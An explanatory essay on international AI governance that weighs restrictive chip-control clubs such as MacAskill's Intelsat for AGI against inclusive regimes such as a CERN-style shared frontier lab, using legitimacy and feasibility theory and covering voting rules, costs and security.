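# An inclusive AI regime as the standard for judging a restrictive one

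## What is being compared, and why does the comparison matter?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the training runs that produce them. Some proposals for governing it would set up a restrictive club, in which a few states control frontier AI and deny other states the right or the means to build it. Others would set up an inclusive regime, which nearly any state could join on the same terms and with a say in the rules. An inclusive regime could be a shared frontier lab, a single international organisation that builds frontier AI for its member states. It could also be a licensing agency, an international body whose approval developers (or the states that regulate them) would need before anyone trained or traded frontier AI. Neither kind of inclusive regime exists for AI yet, so comparing one with a club mostly means comparing two proposals.

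People who defend a club tend to compare it with something worse, while its critics tend to compare it with something better. An institution's comparison case (also called the counterfactual or baseline) is the alternative against which we measure its benefits. The choice of comparison case can determine whether we judge a restrictive club to be good or bad before anyone has looked closely at it.

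Suppose five states pool their frontier AI work under common safety rules and use their control of advanced chips to stop everyone else from training comparable systems. They sell finished AI services to the rest of the world, where three quarters of humanity lives. The scores below are invented, and they run from 0 for catastrophe to 100 for the best outcome AI could bring.

| Arrangement | People in the five states | Everyone else |
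|---|---|---|
| No agreement, states race | 30 | 20 |
| The five-state club | 60 | 40 |
| A global halt to frontier training | 40 | 50 |
| An inclusive regime that works | 55 | 65 |

How the same club is judged depends on the alternative. It is better for everybody than no agreement, because a race leaves little time for safety. A global halt would forgo new medicines and other benefits, but it would also stop the five members from pulling further ahead, so in this example outsiders prefer the halt and members prefer the club. Compared with an inclusive regime, the club is slightly better for its members and far worse for the other three quarters.

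The comparison at issue here is with an inclusive regime. Most of the difficulty is in the words "that works" in the last row, because if nobody could bring such a regime about, showing that the club is worse on paper proves very little.

### The comparative-benefit condition

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) propose a standard for judging bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council, under which a better alternative can count against an institution. By legitimacy they mean the right to rule, as distinct from being widely believed to have that right. A legitimate institution is morally justified in making rules and penalizing violations. The people subject to its rules have moral reasons to comply, or at least not to interfere, whatever they think of any particular rule.

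A club that withholds chips from a state for starting a forbidden training run is ruling in this sense, even though the state never joined.

On their account, the case for having such institutions is mainly instrumental, because they provide benefits that states cannot get otherwise. The comparative-benefit condition follows from this. An institution's legitimacy comes into question if an alternative institution passes all four of these tests: it would provide significantly greater benefits, is feasible, is accessible without excessive transition costs, and is minimally acceptable morally.

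The word "significantly" means that existing institutions can't be faulted for missing small gains. Buchanan and Keohane warn against confusing legitimacy with optimal efficiency, and they count stability as a virtue. But they also write that institutions ought to do more than leave everyone better off than they would be with no institution at all. In the invented scores, a defender who shows only that 60 and 40 beat 30 and 20 has therefore not shown enough. Buchanan and Keohane also say that comparative benefit measures benefit by the current situation, but nearly everything people hope for or fear from a frontier AI club is years away, so the comparison has to use forecasts for both sides.

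They use the word "feasible" without analysing it, but their case against global democracy shows what they mean. They reject global democracy as a standard for international institutions partly because there is no political structure to support it, no worldwide public and no consensus that anyone needs it, and they see no reason to expect these in the foreseeable future. This is a judgement about social conditions, since a world parliament is physically possible.

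Transition costs are what people lose or risk in moving from one arrangement to another. For AI they might include months in which laboratories change hands and nobody is clearly responsible for safety, or years of bargaining while the race goes on. These costs depend heavily on the starting point. Before any club exists, the club and the inclusive regime both have to be reached from the same disorderly present. Once the club is running, moving to the inclusive regime would require its members to give up a lead they already hold. The same inclusive regime could therefore pass this test a year before the club forms and fail it five years afterwards, because the founders chose to form the club. Buchanan and Keohane do not discuss whether transition costs that an institution created should count in its favour, though it would be odd to let them count in full.

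Minimal moral acceptability is a deliberately low bar. To meet it, an institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, which are physical security, liberty (at least freedom from slavery, servitude and forced occupations) and subsistence. The test applies to both the restrictive club and the inclusive regime. An inclusive regime that kept giving governments tools for persecuting their own citizens would fail it, however many states belonged to the regime.

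The essay also gives the club's critics a reason not to skip the comparison. Buchanan and Keohane use the term "duty dumping" for assuming that an institution has a duty to do something simply because it could and nobody else is doing it. The five states could share their systems with everyone, but that alone does not show that they wrong anyone by refusing. Critics need to argue separately for the duty or point to a better arrangement.

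### How much hangs on one criterion

A club that loses the comparison is not automatically illegitimate. Besides comparative benefit, Buchanan and Keohane consider minimal moral acceptability and institutional integrity, meaning a reasonable match between an institution's conduct and its declared goals and procedures. They treat the three as "counting principles", John Rawls's term: the more of them an institution satisfies, and the more fully, the stronger its claim to rule. They also look for the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights, and strongly presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. They would not give every such state a veto, but a club that ruled over dozens of unwilling democracies would struggle to meet this condition whichever comparison case one chose.

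The essay makes an exception that matters more for AI than its brief treatment suggests. An institution might fail one or two of the three criteria and still reasonably count as legitimate if there were no feasible and accessible alternative, if having no institution would be sufficiently grim, and if there were reason to believe that the institution had the resources and political will to correct its failing. Someone who defends a five-state club by pointing to an uncontrolled race and adding that nothing wider could work is appealing to the first two conditions, often without addressing the third.

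If an inclusive regime is feasible and passes the other tests, the club has a comparative-benefit problem and loses an excuse for its remaining defects.

Judging any of this requires information about how the club works and what its alternatives would do, much of which the club would hold. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds information outsiders need to assess it. This presumption affects the burden of proof (the duty to give adequate support for a claim when challenged, or see the claim set aside).

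Johan Karlsson Schaffer, a political scientist, thinks the comparative-benefit condition leaves out the main question, which is whose benefit counts. In *The politics of legitimacy in international institutions* (2010), a conference paper marked as work in progress, he imagines an institution for preventing irregular migration. It might benefit the governments of both rich destination countries and the poor countries that people leave, while harming the migrants. A different migration regime might reverse the gains and losses. Unless someone specifies whose gains and losses count, and how to weigh them when they conflict, the calculation gives no guidance. His broader charge is that Buchanan and Keohane keep presenting political disagreement as a lack of knowledge, and so keep prescribing more information.

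That is somewhat unfair, since they acknowledge both the complaint that rich members take unjustifiably large benefits and disagreement over what fairness would require. But the invented scores show that his point about weighting still holds, even when everyone can see the whole table. If the two groups count equally, the club beats the global halt by 50 to 45. If they count by population, the halt wins by 47.5 to 45. The ranking of the club against the inclusive regime depends less on the weights. The club wins only if its members' interests get more than five sixths of the total weight, although they are a quarter of the people. With other numbers, that ranking could also depend on how people are counted.

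### Four things "inclusive" can mean

The word "inclusive" covers at least four separate questions: who may join, who votes, who may touch the technology, and who receives the benefits.

Joining is the most visible form of inclusion, but it can be less voluntary than it looks. Buchanan and Keohane observe that a weak democracy would suffer serious costs by staying out of the WTO, so its membership is hardly a free choice. Membership also does not guarantee control. They note that the World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable to its biggest donors and has to act in line with their interests where those donors agree. Members can also miss out on the benefits. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that the WTO would undermine its claim to legitimacy if it promised the gains of freer trade to all members and then consistently adopted policies that excluded weaker members from those gains.

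Trade bodies hardly face the question of who gets direct access to a technology. For AI, that question is mostly about model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, but a state can use a finished system remotely every day without being able to copy it.

A shared frontier lab could have 150 member states, each with one vote in an assembly that approves the budget. A board of six decides what the lab trains and when, and any board member can block a decision. Staff come from forty countries, but only people cleared by the board members' governments work with the model weights. Every member state can use the finished systems in its hospitals and schools for free. This lab is wide in membership and benefits, narrow in access to the technology, and rather narrow in voting power, since the board makes the most important decisions. The five-state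 club could immediately match the lab's benefits by giving its services away. A health minister in a small country might then notice little difference between the two, apart from the assembly seat.

An inclusive regime, as defined at the start, needs open membership and a real say in the rules for its members. It need not give every member the model weights, and it could divide the benefits in many ways. Arguments about inclusion go wrong when they don't separate membership, rule-making, access to weights and benefits. For example, the risk that a member's spies will steal a model depends mainly on who can get near the weights, and giving 150 states a vote on safety rules need not bring any of them closer. So even if a lab open in all four ways would leak, an inclusive regime that restricts access to the weights might not.

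### Two tests of feasibility

An arrangement is feasible, roughly, if people could actually make it happen. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from that idea in *Political Feasibility* (2012) and offer two tests.

The yes-or-no test concerns hard constraints. An agent can feasibly bring about an outcome by some action, in a given context, only if no hard constraint rules it out. The test of degree concerns soft constraints, which make success less likely but not impossible. One outcome is more feasible than another if, given the soft constraints, the agent concerned would be more likely to achieve it by trying.

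Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turned both into short formulas. Let O be an outcome and A an action that some agent is able to take. For the yes-or-no sense,

$$BF(O) \iff \exists A : P(O \mid A) > 0$$

which means that an outcome is feasible if at least one available action gives it a probability above zero. For the sense of degree,

$$SF(O) = P(O \mid A_{max})$$

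where the action is whichever available one gives the outcome its best chance. Her hard constraints include whatever logic, concepts and the laws of nature make impossible, along with some limits that hold only for a time, such as the absolute limits of a budget or a workforce. Her soft constraints are mostly economic, institutional and cultural.

If "feasible" in the comparative-benefit condition is a yes-or-no matter, an inclusive AI regime qualifies almost automatically, since states have signed near-universal treaties before and no law of nature prevents another. But almost any other decent arrangement would qualify too, so every institution on earth would have some superior "feasible" rival. Lawford-Smith herself thinks the yes-or-no view makes feasibility "all but useless in politics". Treating feasibility as a matter of degree fits the way Buchanan and Keohane dismissed global democracy,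 but it requires a threshold, and they don't give one. They don't say, for example, whether an alternative with a one-in-three chance of success is enough to put a club's legitimacy in question, or whether one in twenty is. Much of the disagreement about whether an inclusive regime is "realistic" may come from people using different cut-offs without stating them.

The yes-or-no test is still useful for judging particular designs. In *Feasibility Four Ways* (2017), the political theorist Alan Hamlin stresses that several actions can each be feasible without being feasible together, and he calls the property that matters co-feasibility. For example, it might be feasible to let engineers from every member state handle the weights, and feasible to keep the weights secret, but not to do both. Hamlin also doubts that the two tests settle as much as they appear to, because the hard questions remain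 in how to distinguish hard from soft constraints and how to understand "trying".

David Wiens, another philosopher, objects to that distinction, arguing that money, institutions and motivation are finite, so the supposedly soft constraints have hard limits too. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, replies that both can be true. Every budget has a hard limit, but the United States could pay for a fairer health system, and only politics, a soft constraint, prevents it. The reply seems right. Similarly, a lack of money is unlikely to be what stops the richest states from founding a shared lab.

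Feasibility also depends on who is supposed to act. Lawford-Smith excludes the agent's own unwillingness from the constraints, because otherwise people could escape any obligation by being unwilling to meet it. Other people's unwillingness does count, as a soft constraint. On this view, a great power's refusal to join makes an inclusive regime less feasible for Brazil but not for the great power itself. Wiens, in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, also counts obstacles that keep an agent from trying. The agent has to be a person or a group with some way of deciding together. Some 190 governments with no common procedure are not an agent, so "the world could set up a licensing agency" is not yet a claim about feasibility. Lawford-Smith is wary of calling an end to global poverty feasible for much the same reason, since the fact that each country could do its part does not solve the collective-action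 problem.

Feasibility also changes over time. Silva repeats Lawford-Smith's example of a person who cannot speak Portuguese today but can enrol in a class today and may later become fluent. Similarly, if inspectors had no reliable way to tell whether a distant data centre was training a forbidden model, a licensing agency that depended on such checks would be infeasible for now, but research on inspection methods might make it feasible later. Anyone who calls an inclusive regime infeasible should therefore specify when it is infeasible, as well as for which agent.

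## What do proposals for a restrictive club say against wider ones?

People who propose a restrictive club tend to dismiss wider arrangements in a sentence or one row of a table, so a reader has to look for their objections in the designs.

The most detailed design is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, which comes with a draft treaty. MacAskill calls the design work in progress and says he does not plan to take it further. He expects to be wrong about many of the specifics but spells them out so that others can criticise them.

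### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans, at any level of expertise. He wants several governments to build it together in an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing states (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany).

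Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", half of it split equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent in stages. Companies could also buy equity, but would get no votes.

Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights, and whether a country is in good standing. These would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The nine founders would together hold 67 per cent of the votes, just over two thirds, so they would never need an outside vote if they agreed with each other. The United States could also block any major decision by itself.

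Members would agree to ban all frontier training outside the project. The draft treaty is a little looser because it would let the club license some of this training. A member could train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP (a count of the calculations used in training) if the project approved and could check that the model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research.

A non-member would be in good standing if it had not trained above that threshold without permission and had not attacked member states. It would get cheap but restricted remote access to the project's models, trade in AI products, a share of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It could not buy frontier chips, which the draft reserves for members. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill also wants chip suppliers to commit to not selling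 to these countries, and gives China and Russia as possible cases.

If Indonesia, for example, stayed out of the project and trained no large AI models, its hospitals could use the project's systems. But the project's voters would decide whether Indonesia was still in good standing, and they could vote against it every time.

The draft still invites every other country to join, including China, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely. If everyone accepted, membership would be nearly universal, but the project would not be an inclusive regime because newcomers could never join on the same terms as the founders. The arrangement is meant to be temporary, and a permanent one is due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

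### The row about a UN-led project

Like Buchanan and Keohane, MacAskill judges whether a proposal is desirable by comparing it with the realistic alternatives, and he compares his own project with three.

| Compared with | In favour of the international project | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| A US-only government project | Limits any one country's power; more legitimate; likelier to share benefits formally; possibly a larger lead | More bureaucracy, so it may fall behind or blunder; more actors, which could make information harder to protect |
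| Private companies under regulation | Likelier to have a monopoly, so less racing; possibly better security | Concentration and abuse of power; less innovation |
| A UN-led global project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; harder for a deadlocked Security Council to block | Less legitimate; China would probably be harder to bring in, so a race or a conflict could follow |

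In the last row, MacAskill grants that the wider project would be more legitimate and more likely to bring in China, whose absence worries him. He doesn't list security among his reasons for preferring the club. In the first row he does list leaks and bureaucracy, as drawbacks of the club compared with a purely American project. Both would presumably get worse with 190 members, but he doesn't make that argument.

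His case for the club therefore rests mostly on its being "more feasible". He calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" and says that he isn't happy about it. He defends it on the grounds that it may be the only feasible way to get some meaningful international governance of AGI, instead of having one nation make every decision. That defence compares the club with American control. It doesn't show that the club is better than a wider project, which is the comparison that made its membership look unjust.

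The concession is also large by Forethought's own standards. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a companion note on the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government, if AI progress speeds up enough.

MacAskill gives reasons why the United States might join his club. The country would share costs, attract foreign talent and secure its chip supply while keeping control of nearly everything. Other countries could also press it to join, for example by withholding the lithography machines that chipmakers need or banning their citizens from working on American AI. He admits that many of these demands are "far outside the current realm of likelihood", but he thinks governments that believed AGI was close would behave very differently from today's.

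Fear of AGI may be enough to make the Netherlands threaten the United States, but it could also make Washington accept terms that look absurd now, which would help the wider project too. MacAskill could answer that only states with some control over the chip supply have anything to threaten with, and he does choose four of the founders on that ground. That would explain why those states get to bargain with Washington, but not why they would have to bargain only for themselves.

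### Chips for Peace and the coalition of democracies

The idea of a club of American allies is older than Forethought's version. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "strategy of control" that would keep cutting-edge AI from anyone outside a small group of those allies. People who propose something similar usually want a wider membership, at least eventually.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that members regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits, and stop non-members from undercutting them. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Membership "should be open to most states" that accept these commitments, and poorer states should help to shape them from the beginning. Members would deny non-members the chips and data centres needed for frontier training.

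O'Keefe objects to a particular kind of inclusive regime rather than to wide membership in general. He thinks an international body that directly regulates each country's AI industry is "out of reach" for now, because states guard their sovereignty and nobody yet knows how to make such a body trustworthy enough. He instead wants common standards that each state writes into its own law, with international inspections, peer reviews and the threat of expulsion. A licensing agency that certified states rather than companies would look rather similar, so his objection does not rule out an inclusive regime of that kind.

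He is undecided about admitting China, and his reason for considering it is strategic. Exclusion works only while the excluded country depends on the club's chips, and he writes that the scheme would be "seriously weakened" if China succeeded in building its own chip industry and were not let in.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, a leading American AI company that would gain if its foreign rivals couldn't buy chips. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and denies them to adversaries. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression. The coalition would begin with ideologically aligned democracies and then admit less aligned countries that were prepared to meet its standards, while staying outside became steadily less attractive. Amodei writes that "ideally, the entire world would eventually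 join."

He objects to admitting certain governments before they change, not to a coalition with 190 members. His reason is the power that AI could give a country. He compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

By September 2026 Amodei was also asking the industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) sets out three steps: outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and then an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", with attention to how anyone would verify compliance. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him as saying that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls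 for pacing AI frontier model development*, he wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible" while they slow down, and considers a global agreement on the pace of development "unlikely".

These two aims are hard to pursue together. KNBA also quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asks what cooperation on safety would look like for China while the United States restricts its access to advanced chips. Amodei's answer in the June essay was that the restrictions make joining the coalition worthwhile. That works if the excluded country expects fair treatment once it joins and expects to stay behind otherwise.

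### Tegmark's reply

In an earlier version of Amodei's argument, the coalition gains a decisive advantage by "scaling quickly", using military superiority as the stick and shared benefits as the carrot. Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, calls this a suicide race, in which both sides lose as soon as either one finishes, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser. Tegmark thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. He argues that if the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

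Tegmark's argument depends on its premise about control. Someone who thinks developers will probably keep control of AGI, and that a dictatorship that built it first might last forever, can accept his account of the incentives and still prefer to race. Tegmark and Amodei mostly disagree about whether loss of control or a permanent dictatorship is more likely. Amodei has since moved some way towards Tegmark by calling for a slower pace, but he still wants to keep the lead.

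Tegmark's reply gives little support to an inclusive regime. If nobody can control AGI, AGI built by a shared frontier lab with 190 members would be no safer than AGI built by five allies. He recommends that each country adopt binding safety standards for its own reasons, as countries do for drugs and aircraft, and keep AGI off the market until its developers can give quantitative safety guarantees. The United States and China would then be "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world to follow suit". Of the options given invented scores in the previous section, his proposal is closest to the global halt, with the United States and China enforcing it.

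### How well the objections are supported

The stated reasons for preferring a club fall under security, slowness or deadlock, and refusal by great powers.

O'Keefe makes the best security argument about leaks, which is that a state might join, collect chips or model weights as its share of the benefits, and then leave with them. This could happen, but it is an objection to handing over chips and weights, not to wide membership. MacAskill says only that more actors could make information harder to protect. His own design would encrypt the weights, if technically feasible, and split them among the founders so that no government could use them alone. He picks the Five Eyes partly because they already share secrets, but he includes the four chip states because of their bargaining power, so even this club gives up some trust for other advantages.

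The other security worry is that hostile governments would have powerful AI at all. Amodei argues this at some length, though by analogy and from a conditional premise (that AI will soon amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"). Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances would stop mattering. Even if an autocracy shouldn't lead in AI, that doesn't rule out its being one member among many in a regime where nobody leads. Amodei would need to show that its vote, or its use of the finished systems, is dangerous enough to keep it out. MacAskill's "fewer concessions to authoritarian countries" has the same gap, since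 he never specifies the concessions.

The argument that a wider regime would be slow is weaker. MacAskill's claim that small groups agree faster, for which he cites Intelsat, is plausible. But it concerns the founding, and a regime could begin small and still offer later members equal terms. His point about the Security Council assumes that the Council, where five states have vetoes, would run a UN-led project, but a wide regime could leave daily decisions to a small elected board. His own project gets its speed from its voting rules, since the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide most matters however many countries join.

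The main objection in the club proposals is that some countries would refuse to join a wider project. MacAskill argues that the United States has little reason to accept an equal vote because it could plausibly build AGI alone. He calls it a "presumption" that Washington would not accept China as a founder. But countries may refuse to join a club too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal on pacing AI that keeps it permanently in second place. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay in Current Affairs, faults Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. MacAskill's own table gives the UN-led project a better chance of including China. On his account, the wider project risks losing the United States and the club risks losing China, but he counts only the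 first as a problem of feasibility.

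## How would a shared international frontier lab work?

A shared frontier lab needs members, money, buildings, staff and a rule for when to stop a training run. MacAskill specifies none of these when he compares his club with a "UN-led global project". Since 2023, other writers have worked out parts of the design, usually calling it a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

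A shared frontier lab is a joint project to build frontier models, but the label "CERN for AI" is also used for other things. According to *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the Simon Institute has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the label. Some people use it to mean a public counterweight to commercial labs, others an institute that tests other developers' models, and others a way to keep European computing competitive.

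### The plans of 2023 and their successors

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed the most ambitious version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing power, and any state could sign its treaty and share in the results. *Taking control* (2023) repeated the plan and added a global cap on computing. Hausenloy and colleagues set political feasibility aside and give no voting rule.

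Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, were more cautious. Besides a scientific panel and a body to set and monitor standards, they described a Frontier AI Collaborative. This partnership of governments and companies would build cutting-edge AI, or buy access to it, and pass it on to countries poorly served by the market. One example they draw on is Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. They also described an AI Safety Project, a large research centre that would borrow models from their developers.

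Both papers date from 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, and the more detailed plans since then have mostly had fewer members. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a design for a European lab. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) would have the United States and its allies do frontier training and would leave agreements with adversaries to the last phase. MacAskill's plan, with its nine founders, followed in 2026.

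Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, still hopes in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* that every country will eventually join. He calls his plan rambling and incomplete. The philosopher Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would open ownership of AI companies to investors everywhere, without states having to join anything. None of these writers has worked out a lab that 190 states would run on equal terms, so anyone who wants to assess one has to combine parts of their proposals.

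### Treaty and founding members

Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to grow out of national bans. The United States and a few other countries, which together oversee most advanced AI development, would each forbid large training runs. They would then combine their bans in a treaty and found the lab, with an early and credible promise that every other country could take part. Signatories would require cloud companies to block oversized runs. They would also deny AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

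Brundage suggests a start that requires less trust. One company might put 1 per cent of its computing power into the project, a second might match it, and the first might then go to 3 per cent, so nobody takes a large risk in one step. States and companies could also sign pledges that bind them only once enough others have signed, which is a sensible answer to the fear of giving something up first.

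Brundage wants the United States to lead from the beginning, with early roles for the rest of the Five Eyes, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands and some partnership with the EU. He thinks the question of China "can't be postponed for too long". MacAskill's list of founders is nearly the same. An inclusive lab and a restrictive club could therefore start with the same dozen states and would differ in their terms for newcomers, which Brundage hasn't drafted.

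The Centre for Future Generations proposes setting up the lab as a "Joint Undertaking", which EU law already allows, so no new treaty would be needed. The lab would be accountable to EU institutions but keep some of a start-up's flexibility. EU and European Economic Area states would found it with partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, and other countries might later join in outer tiers. This is probably the quickest legal route, but it is open to only a few dozen states.

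The EU has so far begun a smaller project, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Centre for Future Generations thinks it could become the research hub of the larger plan if the Commission designs it well. But Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the CERN model.

### Money, chips and sites

CERN's yearly budget is roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in AI data centres (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). At that rate, the four companies together would spend about as much in a day as CERN does in a year.

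The European plan would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. Its annual cost would be some eight or nine times CERN's budget and around 2 per cent of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the EU's cap of €400 million for a single "AI factory" would buy and connect about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, when OpenAI was already building clusters of more than 100,000. At that price, €30 billion would pay for 375,000 chips if the lab bought nothing else.

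A shared lab would also have to keep up with larger training runs. Belfield estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could use 2×10^29 FLOP, ten thousand times as much as GPT-4. It would need tens of millions of chips (counted in units of Nvidia's older H100) and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. Reaching that scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. He made this estimate in 2024, assuming that training runs would keep growing. If they don't, both a shared lab and a rival one would be easier to afford.

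Governments could raise sums like these. CERN's members pay in rough proportion to national income. If a frontier lab raised $100 billion a year in the same way, the United States would pay $26 billion, since it has 26 per cent of world output on the figure Bostrom uses. The full $100 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of annual world output. But the four companies would spend about seven times as much as the lab.

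Buying chips on this scale would also require permission from a few governments. American companies own most frontier chips, and Chatham House, the London think tank, notes that most leading labs are in the United States and China. Brundage describes China as far behind in chip volume but close in algorithms and engineering skill. Belfield adds that many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers worldwide. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a site because it is stable and on good terms with both the United States and China, though a lab there would still depend on chips whose supply Washington can block.

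Construction might be the easier part. Chatham House notes that more than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on CERN's largest accelerator over a decade, whereas an AI data centre consists of standard servers, which its owners can add as they arrive. Brundage proposes that the participating companies build secure data centres together, sharing power and guards while each keeps its own chips, and later combine training runs across sites. This would be much cheaper than starting from nothing. He also says frontier AI companies now hold much less than half of the relevant chips, so pooling could produce a stronger lab than any of them has alone.

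The lab could occupy one site or several. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single closed site but, citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, each with its own scientific direction. A network would have more sites to guard, but it would let researchers try more approaches, and the other labs could carry on if a host government seized one.

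### How far the comparison with CERN goes

Niels Bohr and other scientists lobbied European governments for a shared laboratory after the Second World War, and CERN opened in 1954 under UNESCO's auspices. It now has about two dozen member states, nearly all European. Each sends two delegates to the council, one for the government and one for the country's scientists, but has a single vote. The council decides by simple majority. Chatham House thinks this arrangement stops any one member from abusing its position. The council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

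CERN is a seventy-year-old working example of states sharing very expensive equipment and voting as equals. The comparison is weaker on secrecy, because CERN's convention rules out work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Anyone who copied a frontier lab's model weights would have the whole product, whereas copying data at CERN only yields results it would have released anyway.

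MAGIC would be closer to a weapons laboratory. Its computers would not be connected to the internet. Its scientists would undergo background checks, do compartmentalized work, and could go to prison for breaking their non-disclosure agreements. Even signatory states would receive research only after vetting. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that inclusion may directly conflict with security, and recommend "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". Recruiters would weigh expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks against the wish for staff from many countries.

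A ban on military work would be hard to enforce, because a general-purpose model that can plan logistics or find software flaws is useful to an army whatever its builders intended. Brundage defines his proposed lab as civilian but calls military use one of the hardest parts of the plan. He leaves open whether the lab should allow defensive military projects.

CERN's members also didn't have to give up anything they already had, because CERN had no commercial competitors and no government had to close a national champion. A frontier lab, by contrast, would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Chatham House warns that researchers may not want to work for a public body that lags behind those companies. Ho and colleagues worry that a shared centre might instead succeed in attracting safety researchers and draw them away from the companies that have the dangerous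 systems, so they suggest dual appointments.

### Who decides on training and release

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, look for designs that are equally capable but provably safe, and then scale up slowly. If it could not prove a design safe, it would stop building and wait. They don't say who would judge the proof. *Taking control* leaves that judgment to "world leaders and AI experts".

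The European plan is more specific. A board of member states has ultimate control, and two independent expert boards check the work and give public feedback. One covers the lab's mission, and the other covers scaling and deployment.

CERN's rule of one vote per member state would be difficult to extend to the whole world. With 190 members, 96 could outvote the rest, and the 96 least populous countries have only about a twentieth of the world's people. The United States, India and China would know this before they joined. A lab could instead require two majorities for its most important decisions, one of states and one weighted by population or contributions. Small countries would keep real influence without being able to overrule most of humanity.

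Stopping a training run and releasing a model don't need the same rule either. A small on-call board could pause training within hours, while a release could wait for a wide vote. Brundage sees a danger in rules that make delay easy, because a state with a secret project could keep voting for delay until it had caught up. He suggests giving some decisions to people chosen by lot, whose only stake would be humanity's continued thriving. He also wants governments and the public to help set how much risk the lab may take before each increase in capability.

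His general principle is that a lab can concentrate the technology in one place and still distribute power over it. Bostrom offers a mechanism that would suit this, although he designed it to protect foreign investors in an American company. Suppose 30 countries each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres run only while at least 20 of them keep sending signed messages. Shutting the lab down would then take at least 11 countries acting together. The cryptography for this exists, but it is much less certain that it would stop a host government from removing the chips and rewiring them.

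### Whether rival labs continue

A lab with a seventh of its competitors' money can stay at the frontier only if the competitors stop, shrink or join it. According to the LessWrong post, a new lab would be two or three generations behind the companies unless those companies paused.

MAGIC solves this by outlawing them. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, which is a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4 and a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. They would lower it as algorithms became more efficient, and each reduction would bring more companies under the ban. The ban would also bind the founders, unlike the rules of a club whose members keep frontier AI for themselves. That difference might not matter to a state that refused to sign, since it would lose its chips under either arrangement.

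Brundage's plan relies on the shared lab gradually absorbing other frontier projects. Smaller projects would remain outside it, and competing with the lab at the frontier might become illegal as membership grew. In the meantime the lab would gain an advantage by drawing on engineers from everywhere and letting few of its own discoveries out. To prevent leaks it would have to divide its secrets among teams, and Brundage concedes that too much division could destroy outsiders' trust in the lab.

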